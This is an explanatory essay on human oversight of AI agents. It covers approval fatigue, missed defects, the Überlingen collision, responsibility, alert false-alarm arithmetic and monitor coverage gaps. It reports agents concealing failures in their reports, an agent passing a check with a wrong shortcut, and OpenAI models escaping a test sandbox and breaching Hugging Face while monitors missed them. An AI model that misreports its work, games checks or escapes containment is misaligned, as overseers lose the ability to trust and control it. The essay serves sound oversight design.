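Here p is the chance that the change contains a serious fault, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the cost of a fault that gets through, and c is the cost of the check. The table shows the expected saving from one check (the left side of the formula) for two kinds of fault. A batch of wrong invoices costs $3,000 to fix, and a corrupted billing database costs $300,000.

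| How often a change is faulty | Saving per check, wrong invoices | Saving per check, corrupted database |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $60 | $6,000 |
| 1 in 200 | $6 | $600 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.24 | $24 |

If one change in 20 is faulty, a $15 check pays for itself both for ordinary invoice changes and for changes that could corrupt the database. If the agent improves to one faulty change in 200, the programmer should stop checking ordinary invoice changes, because each check would save only $6 on average. But changes that could corrupt the database remain worth checking even at one fault in 5,000, because those mistakes cost much more.

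The calculation also assumes that the programmer knows how reliable the agent is. The break-even point for invoice changes is one fault in 80. A standard rule of thumb is that n changes in a row without a fault rule out a fault rate above 3/n with about 95% confidence. The programmer would therefore need 240 clean changes to establish that the rate is below one in 80, if checks catch every fault. If checks catch only 40% of faults, the programmer needs about 600, because a change that passes may still be faulty. Someone who relaxes after 20 good changes has ruled out only fault rates above about 15%, even with perfect checks.

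A programmer with a deadline has to spend time and effort on the check, but a fault mostly harms the company and its customers. Skipping the check can therefore be a good decision for the programmer even when it is bad for the company.

Other researchers have done a similar analysis of a multi-task flight simulation with one automated task. Their model, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same whatever the automation's reliability, and people with constant, highly reliable automation followed one with a higher penalty. This can happen when the penalty for glancing at a gauge is close to zero and the penalty for missing a malfunction is large, as in the right-hand column of the table. At least in simulations of this kind, poor monitoring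 is hard to defend as a sensible way to save effort.

### Approval fatigue

The person overseeing a coding agent that asks before each risky step is normally also its user, who wants the job finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this person has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. After many requests that were fine, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

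Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage goes beyond the individual session. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who let AI systems do the work get less practice at the judgment they need to supervise it. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

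The evidence in this position paper is mostly indirect. It comes from older research on automation, programmers' own accounts of tedium, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. Letting a chatbot write an essay may well weaken a person's writing, but that person is not overseeing anything. The evidence is stronger for the claim that heavy use of AI can erode skills than for the claim that overseeing AI does. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that Mitchell and colleagues do not test.

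They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Overseeing an agent is harder, but people do learn difficult monitoring jobs, such as air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman left a similar question open in 2001, noting that controllers with experience of unstructured airspace might show less of a delay. The speed of change is the better argument, because an overseer who has learned where one version of an agent tends to go wrong may have to start again with the next.

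Mitchell and colleagues give no figures for how often users approve an agent's requests or interrupt its work. Such figures would be useful, but they would not show whether users are paying attention. Suppose 97 of every 100 requests are fine. An attentive overseer approves 97, and someone who clicks without reading approves 100, so both have very high approval rates. Few interruptions could mean that the agent is working well or that the user isn't watching. To tell attentive users from inattentive ones, a company has to know which requests users should have refused. Failing that, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow when the agent's work becomes more complex.

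### Programmers who checked and still missed the fault

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because the researchers planted the faults. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit or test it, or question the agent, before handing it in. Two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

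One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each one.

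| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved a participant accepting the result without looking further. In the other 37, the participant did something extra, and it was usually the wrong thing. In the complacency experiments, a person who looked at the right gauge would see the malfunction, but here people looked without knowing what to look for. Lack of effort probably also played some part, since asking the agent to "check" its own code is easy, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks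 where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Confidence was a poor guide, as it had been for the controllers in 1997. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly on the one they caught. A company that wants to use self-reports would probably learn more by asking overseers what they checked than how sure they are.

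Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at the effect of recent success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers cautiously suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may be enough to undo this. The second figure comes from only six people, and it is suspiciously low. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure fixed about 39% of silent defects, so if alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen to about that level, not to 9%. Something else, possibly chance, probably lowered it further.

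More data support the improvement between the two halves of the experiment. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They continued to do extra checks in about 92% of tasks, but they recognised defects more often, and their checks seem to have become better targeted. The experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the results from that of practice, but participants did improve at overseeing an agent within one session. The experiment was too short to test Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, which describes what may happen over months of routine approvals.

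### Which conditions agent users share

The finding about competing tasks probably applies even more to agent users than to controllers. A controller on duty has one job, whereas people give work to an agent largely so that they can do something else. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while the agent worked. But the measured effect of divided attention comes from the 1993 flight simulation, so applying it to agents is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

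Late detection matters in only some forms of AI oversight. When someone is watching an agent live, a two-minute delay can mean that a mass email goes out before they stop it. The same delay hardly matters when someone is reviewing finished code that nobody has yet put to use. That reviewer needs to find the fault, even if late, and the 2001 experiment found no significant difference in detection rates between watching and controlling.

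The evidence on memory is weaker. An overseer may well have a poorer grasp of code they didn't write, much as controllers who only monitored seemed to have a poorer grasp of altitudes. *Looks Fine to Me* cannot confirm this, because its participants never reviewed their own code.

None of these experiments reproduced the long stretches of good work that the standard explanation begins with. Metzger and Parasuraman scripted conflicts into the traffic, and four of every six tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* started with faulty code. So people growing used to an agent that is nearly always right can't explain why 61% of silent defects got through. An overseer whose agent makes one serious mistake in 200 changes might go months without encountering one.

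## Being responsible for decisions one cannot follow

When an overseer misses a serious mistake, their name is usually on the approval. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on four things, and an overseer may have some without the others. The first is formal responsibility, which a contract, rule or law assigns. The others are the power to change the outcome, the knowledge to judge what should change, and the time to use both. A programmer who approves the invoice agent's tax fix may be formally responsible and have a working reject button, but know little about tax. Another may know plenty about tax but have only two minutes to decide before the invoices go out.

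### What the 2010 controllers accepted

In NASA's 2010 simulation, software detected the conflicts and solved most of them, and controllers handled the exceptions. Homola and colleagues asked participants how easy it would have been to tell whether a conflict was imminent without the software. The average answer was 1.44 on a five-point scale, or "almost impossible". They also asked whether a controller who intervenes in a conflict should become the responsible party. All 16 answers were yes, with two left blank. (Only twelve people took part, so some must have answered more than once.)

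The two results can be reconciled, because a controller can depend on software to find a conflict and still stand behind the solution they choose. The second question covered only conflicts in which the controller stepped in, and by then the software had usually flagged the problem.

The written comments were more cautious. One participant accepted responsibility if there was enough time to fix the problem. Another did not see how anyone could blame a controller for a conflict that was already impossible to resolve when it reached them. A third proposed that whoever issues an instruction is responsible for it, whether controller or computer, but called a minute or two of warning "a VERY grey area".

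The third participant's rule is appealing, but it has two gaps. A computer cannot lose its licence or compensate anyone, so a person or organisation has to answer for its instructions. Two instructions can also be reasonable separately but dangerous together. When a controller stopped an aircraft's descent and the tactical program turned the crossing aircraft anyway, the rule would have made each responsible for its own instruction and nobody for the combination.

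Participants described their workload as low in 33 of 46 ratings, but individual conflicts still left them short of time. Even in a quiet hour, a conflict can appear with 90 seconds left to resolve it.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Aviation has settled who decides in the last half minute before a possible collision. Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of the controller. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an online account of the accident described below, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, which reply with their height, and calculates the time until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before that point, which tells pilots to look out for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction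 to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The designers assumed that pilots would obey at once, without asking the controller.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to Zurich. One controller was handling all of Zurich's traffic while a colleague rested. The official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), found that management had tolerated this practice for years. The controller repeatedly had to turn to a second screen ten feet away to handle a late arrival at a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled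 the visual conflict alert and the main telephone line.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeys. The Tupolev's copilot objects that the system says to climb, but the commander answers that the controller is guiding them down |
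| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 19 | The controller warns the Tupolev of traffic on its right at 36,000 feet. The Boeing is on its left and already descending |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

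The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the two would have moved apart.

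Both crews were also following their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator used FAA guidance that clearly put TCAS first. The BFU blamed the difference partly on international rules that were incomplete and partially contradictory.

A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, also saw a conflict alert for the two aircraft and tried three times to phone the unit in Zurich, which was responsible for them but unaware of the conflict. The controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but regulations required controllers to coordinate with the responsible unit before acting outside their own area.

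In 2003 the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under ICAO's rules, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path. Until the manoeuvre is over, the controller is also not responsible for separating the aircraft from others that the manoeuvre affects.

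Responsibility therefore shifts along with authority, and nobody has to understand the calculation. The pilot is responsible for obeying promptly, not for judging whether "climb" is correct. One remaining weakness is that the controller learns about the change only when a pilot has time to report it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported it 23 seconds after receiving their advisory.

This works because TCAS has a very narrow job, with two possible directions and current data from both aircraft. NASA's tactical program had a similar job in the last three minutes, but Homola and colleagues describe no comparable rule about whose instruction took priority. Such rules can be tested in human-in-the-loop simulations. *Aircraft Deconfliction Responsibility Across En Route Sectors in NextGen Separation Assurance* (Cabrall, 2010) used one to compare two rules for which controller should solve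 a conflict predicted in another sector. Participants preferred the rule that let responsibility extend across the boundary. Under that rule they spent less time coordinating and solved conflicts faster, though measures of how the aircraft fared did not differ significantly.

A company could apply the TCAS principle to an AI agent where an automatic safeguard is more reliable than a hurried person. For example, it could block any payment above a fixed limit, whatever the agent or its user says. That would not help with most approvals, which require judging whether the agent's work is right.

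### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described what tends to happen without such a rule in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Automation takes over much of the control, but a person stays formally in charge. After an accident, people look for someone who could have acted differently, and the operator is the easiest to find. Elish's examples, which include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, show that this happens but not how often.

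The aftermath of Überlingen only partly fits the argument. A man who lost his family in the collision killed the Zurich controller in 2004. But the BFU, which by law investigates to prevent accidents and not to assign blame, listed management failures among the causes. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide. Blame can reach managers, but here that took independent investigators with access to cockpit recordings, radar data and staffing practices.

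Prevot's review traced few of the 42 losses of separation in the 2010 simulation to controllers' errors of judgment. An inquiry based only on who was on duty could still have blamed a controller for each one.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a way to decide when an overseer deserves blame. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that an overseer with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for preventing a harm. To be effective, the overseer also needs fitting intentions. The table applies these conditions to two situations in the 2010 simulation.

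| Condition | What it means | Conflict passed to the controller with several minutes left | Conflict detected in the last three minutes, or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to change the outcome | Yes, by rerouting either aircraft | Limited, with little time to manoeuvre and no way to suspend the tactical program |
| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the danger and how to prevent it | Mostly, because the software showed the conflict and checked new routes | Weak, or absent if the software missed the conflict |
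| Self-control | Being able to decide and carry the decision out | Probably, given experienced staff and regular breaks | Probably, though under pressure |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to prevent the harm | Yes, alongside duties for weather and schedules | Yes |

By this test, the controllers were responsible for conflicts that reached them early but not for most of those that appeared late. Their own comments suggested much the same. The design also partly caused their limited knowledge. With 60 aircraft in a sector, full labels would have covered the screen, so by default the display showed little more than each aircraft's altitude. Aircraft also had advance clearance to climb and descend without the controller's involvement.

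The test needs an addition for people who cause their own ignorance. A programmer who approves code without opening it does not know about the fault in it, so on a strict reading of the test they are not responsible for the fault. The natural answer is to look at the earlier decision that left the code unread. If the programmer had the time and skill to read it and chose not to, they are responsible for that choice. The company is responsible instead if it gave them 200 changes to approve in an afternoon.

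Sterz and colleagues also warn about pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people feel when they have little real choice. They had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone go through ten emergencies. In each, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system made all six actions selectable, or only four, two or one. It always left the correct action available, except in the last emergency, where every action led to a crash.

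Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and less knowledgeable about the situation. They did not hold the developer more responsible. People with two options felt as responsible as people with six. But only the group with one option made more accurate decisions, so the safest design also left people feeling least responsible. A company could make its overseers feel more responsible by adding a bad option, which Faas and colleagues warn designers against. The experiment measured feelings after a simulated crash, which may affect how hard people try but do not establish who deserves blame.

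### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in hiring, education and policing. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues quote, the overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

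- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it for problems
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These duties fall mainly on the company that provides the system, which has to make such oversight possible. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

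The five points cover power and knowledge but not time. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can undermine both. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the experts' main requests was a clear account of their role and responsibilities. A court might well decide that 15 seconds per case is not effective oversight, but it would have to rely on Article 14's general requirement.

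The Act originally set these duties to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check the current text before relying on these dates. The agent that corrects the tax on invoices would probably fall outside Article 14, because it is unlikely to count as high-risk.

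### What an agent's overseer gets to see

When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because they could approve important actions, interrupt the agent or take over. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote this as an example of treating the power to intervene as oversight. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can see the relevant parts of its work and can control what it does. In the systems they observed, developers put more effort into buttons and approval requests than into helping users understand what the agent did.

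Their report, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the allowed margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

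The lead researcher also described a less visible error. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. An agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can shift every label of the fly's movement by one frame, and the code will still run and produce a plausible graph.

These researchers had advantages that most overseers lack. They knew the correct method, and examining the agent's work was their job. The fieldwork shows how a correct-looking answer can hide a bad procedure, but not how often this happens.

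Logs provide some of the missing knowledge, but reading them takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to answer a trivia question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. A user reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read the log.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. When reviewing finished work, participants relied heavily on the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and did not care what happened in between. Others were much stricter. One approved every line of code individually because colleagues in meetings needed that developer to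 know exactly how the code worked.

Reading an agent's plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding before work starts. The plan is poor evidence of what the agent went on to do, because agents often revise their approach when they run into errors or missing data. The interviews date from mid-2025, and agents have improved since then, so plans may now be more reliable. But better agents take on longer tasks, which give them more chances to depart from the plan.

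An agent's final report has a similar weakness. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Even a report with no false statements could mislead if it left out an obstacle that had stopped the agent from doing part of the work.

Suppose the invoice agent cannot find the file of reduced tax rates, applies the standard rate to everything and reports that the tax calculation now works. The programmer can reject the change and may have a whole afternoon to consider it, but has no reason to look for the missing file. Instructing the agent to report every obstacle might help, but only if the agent follows the instruction. The company could also use ordinary software to list every file the agent tried and failed to open, so that the programmer does not have to rely on the agent's report.

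### Managers who cannot check their specialists

A hospital manager is responsible for surgeons whose operations the manager could neither perform nor judge. The manager normally answers for hiring qualified people, giving them enough staff and acting on warnings, rather than for each cut a surgeon makes. Overseers of AI agents could be in the same position, responsible for an agent's work without following its every decision. The inquiry into Überlingen similarly criticised Skyguide's management for leaving one controller alone at night, not for failing to spot the Boeing.

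This arrangement depends on institutions that do some of the checking. Exams and licences show that a surgeon can do the job. Other surgeons can review a doubtful case. Surgeons have a duty to report complications and can lose their licence for hiding them. When something goes badly wrong, outside investigators can demand the records.

AI agents have only some of these. Benchmarks resemble exams, but the agent in the fly experiment passed with the wrong method, and a company may switch to a new version it has not tested. A second agent can review the first one's work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same task and trusted the answer more when they agreed. Such checks catch some mistakes, though two models trained on similar data may make the same ones. An agent has no licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that sells it or the one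 that uses it.

The gap in investigation is the easiest for companies to close themselves. Passi and Singh recommend that an organisation insist on access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent, so that neither depends on the vendor's goodwill after a failure. The organisation should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, who can stop the agent and who can require it to redo its work. These people need time and training to do this. Air traffic control already has much of this, including recordings that investigators can replay second by second.

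Where such arrangements exist, a company can limit the overseer's responsibility to what that person can check. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted people to be fully responsible for the tests and to treat the code as a black box. For the invoice agent, the programmer would be responsible for comparing the new invoices with a set that an accountant had verified, and the manager would be responsible for having chosen the agent. The tests would have to be much better than the supplied checks in *Looks Fine to Me*, which did not reveal the silent defects. Otherwise, the programmer would still be approving work that they could not judge.

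## Alerts: deciding which cases reach the overseer

A company whose AI agents take thousands of actions a day cannot have a person look at each one, so it needs a way to pick the few that a person will see. Management by exception can be no better than this selection. In NASA's 2010 simulation, software made the selection by comparing each solution with fixed limits on turns, height and speed. Other systems look for signs of danger and raise an alert.

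### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alerting system can err by staying silent about a dangerous case, which is a miss, or by raising an alert about a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Most systems calculate some measure of danger and raise an alert when it crosses a threshold. An air traffic conflict alert, for example, projects the paths of two aircraft forward and warns the controller if they are about to lose separation. If its designers make it project further ahead, it will catch more conflicts in time but also warn about more aircraft that were going to turn or level off anyway.

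Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers need a better measure, such as a more accurate prediction of how fast an aircraft will climb.

The National Research Council noted in 1998 that designers of air traffic alerts choose thresholds that minimise misses, because a missed collision does far more harm than a needless warning. AI developers face the same choice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses software to block requests that look dangerous. For Claude Fable 5, the company widened the safety margin, accepting that the software would block more harmless requests in order to be more confident of catching harmful ones.

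### Why most alerts can be false

An overseer who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the base rate, meaning how often the dangerous event occurs among all the cases checked, as well as on the quality of the system. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

share of alerts that are real = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, h is the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that trigger one). The numerator represents alerts for dangerous cases, and the denominator represents all alerts.

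The Council worked through an example with a hit rate of 0.999, a false alarm rate of 0.059 and a base rate of 0.001. Out of a million cases, 1,000 are dangerous, and the system catches 999 of them. It also raises an alert for 5.9% of the 999,000 harmless cases, which makes 58,941 false alarms. Only 1 alert in 60 is real, although the system misses almost nothing. (The Council printed 1 in 59.)

Harmful actions by an AI agent may be rarer still. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or ten a day. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A person spends two minutes reviewing each alert. The table compares this monitor with a better one and with the same monitor at a higher threshold.

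| Monitor | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share real | Harmful actions missed | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 95% caught, 1% false alarms | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 34 hours |
| Better: 95% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 19.5 | 9.5 | 49% | 0.5 | 39 minutes |
| Original with a higher threshold: 60% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 16 | 6 | 38% | 4 | 32 minutes |

The original monitor would keep more than four people busy full time. Cutting its false alarms a hundredfold solves that problem, but if the company does this by raising the alert threshold, the monitor catches only 60% of harmful actions, as the last row shows. That figure comes from the standard model of signal detection, in which the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With the original figures, the centres of the curves are about four standard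 deviations apart. A threshold that flags only 0.01% of harmless actions lies almost at the centre of the harmful curve, so 40% of harmful actions fall below it.

A monitor can be worth having even if 99% of its alerts are false. At the rate assumed earlier for the invoice agent, $15 for ten minutes, each review costs $3, so the original monitor costs about $320 for each harmful action it catches. A better test is the cost of the extra catches from lowering the threshold. The lower threshold catches 3.5 more harmful actions a day than the higher one and needs about 993 more reviews, or roughly $850 for each extra catch. The company should accept the extra alerts only if a harmful action typically costs more than that. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer will still recognise a real alert after hundreds of false ones, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

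### How controllers respond to frequent false alerts

People who get many false alarms may begin to ignore alerts or respond to them late, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task that resembled flying while an alert helped them watch for traffic conflicts. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with it less and tracked better, presumably because they were paying less attention to the alerts.

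Something similar happened in real cockpits. According to the National Research Council, early versions of TCAS and of a system that warns pilots when they are nearing the ground gave too many false alarms because of bugs, and pilots tended to trust both systems less than was warranted.

The evidence from control rooms is different. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared the records of 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said on the radio. The FAA commissioned the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. In en route centres, controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts. None of those alerts involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a failure to keep the required separation, so the missing responses are not clear evidence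 of a cry-wolf effect.

Many of these alerts came too late to be useful. Across all facilities, when controllers responded to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. Of the en route alerts, 31% were so brief that the controller must have already dealt with the problem or it had gone away by itself. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct by the software's rules but give the controller no useful information. They warn that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers, but their data do not show that this had happened.

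Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for the cry-wolf effect using radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. (The false alarm rate in Bayes' theorem is instead the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert.) At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not miss more of the true ones or respond to them later, and losses of separation were no more common. The researchers concluded that "cry-wolf appeared to be absent".

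This is good evidence about working controllers, but a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect. The two field studies may also overlap, since Wickens commented on the FAA team's analysis and both studies covered five en route centres.

The results most likely differ from those in the laboratory because controllers do not depend on the alert. They have been following the traffic and often know why the software is wrong. For example, it may predict a conflict because it has no record that a climbing aircraft is about to level off. The student pilots had another task to do and probably relied on the alert more.

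Most overseers of AI agents are more like the student pilots. Someone who receives an alert about step 140 of a run they have not been following has no opinion of their own to compare with the alert. The field result therefore offers little reassurance to a company that plans to send its overseers hundreds of false alerts.

The finding may not hold for every control room either, since it comes from centres where half the alerts were real. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers a system in West African upper airspace where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Controllers there saw a real alert about twice a year, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would respond.

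Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts that become more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent, and a snooze function that brings back a dismissed alert under certain conditions. Both would suit AI agents. For example, a programmer could dismiss a warning that the invoice agent is reading billing records, and the warning would return if the agent started to change them. The National Research Council made the simpler suggestion of telling users in advance that alerts will inevitably include false alarms when the problem they warn about is rare.

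### When no alert comes

In a silent failure, something goes wrong and the person gets no alert. One example in the Council's 1998 report is a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed because of a sensor problem and slowly took the ship off course. The crew did not check other sources of position, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket. NASA's 2008 trial included a planned silent failure, in which the data link stopped working without an alert.

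Some silent failures happen because the alerting system shares the agent's fault. Suppose a company checks the invoice agent's work with a program that recalculates the tax on every invoice. If the program uses the same outdated table of tax rates as the agent, it will repeat the agent's errors and raise no alert. More checks that use this table would miss the same errors. The company could reveal the fault with a set of invoices that an accountant has verified without using the table.

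In other cases the monitor works but nobody runs it on the cases it should check. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched these classifiers off for about 50,000 contractors who were giving feedback on the models. The setting also stopped the system from logging what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers had no flags to check.

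Anthropic then used one of its models to search the contractors' messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. A monitor working at this scale needs a very low false alarm rate, because a 1% rate would have produced about 1.3 million flags in this search.

A gap in coverage had worse results at OpenAI. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's monitors at the time, which read models' written reasoning, covered most internal use of coding agents but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have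 alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident.

One alert did reach people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but on-call staff underestimated the problem and decided that the test did not need to stop.

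OpenAI now expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike air traffic, a test can usually be paused. Limiting the rule to the most severe alerts is sensible because, with a low base rate of real problems, applying it to every alert would constantly interrupt work.

A company can find some silent failures by regularly giving the monitor a harmless test case that should trigger an alert. It should also track how many actions the monitor has checked, a count that would have been zero for Anthropic's contractors. Without that count, the company can't tell from a report of no alerts whether the monitor found nothing or never ran.

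### What automated monitors of AI agents read

An automated monitor, often an AI model, can examine an agent's actions, its written reasoning, and its internal computation. Actions are the most direct evidence of harm, but they may reveal a problem only after the agent has done something wrong. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may find a plan to cheat before the agent carries it out.

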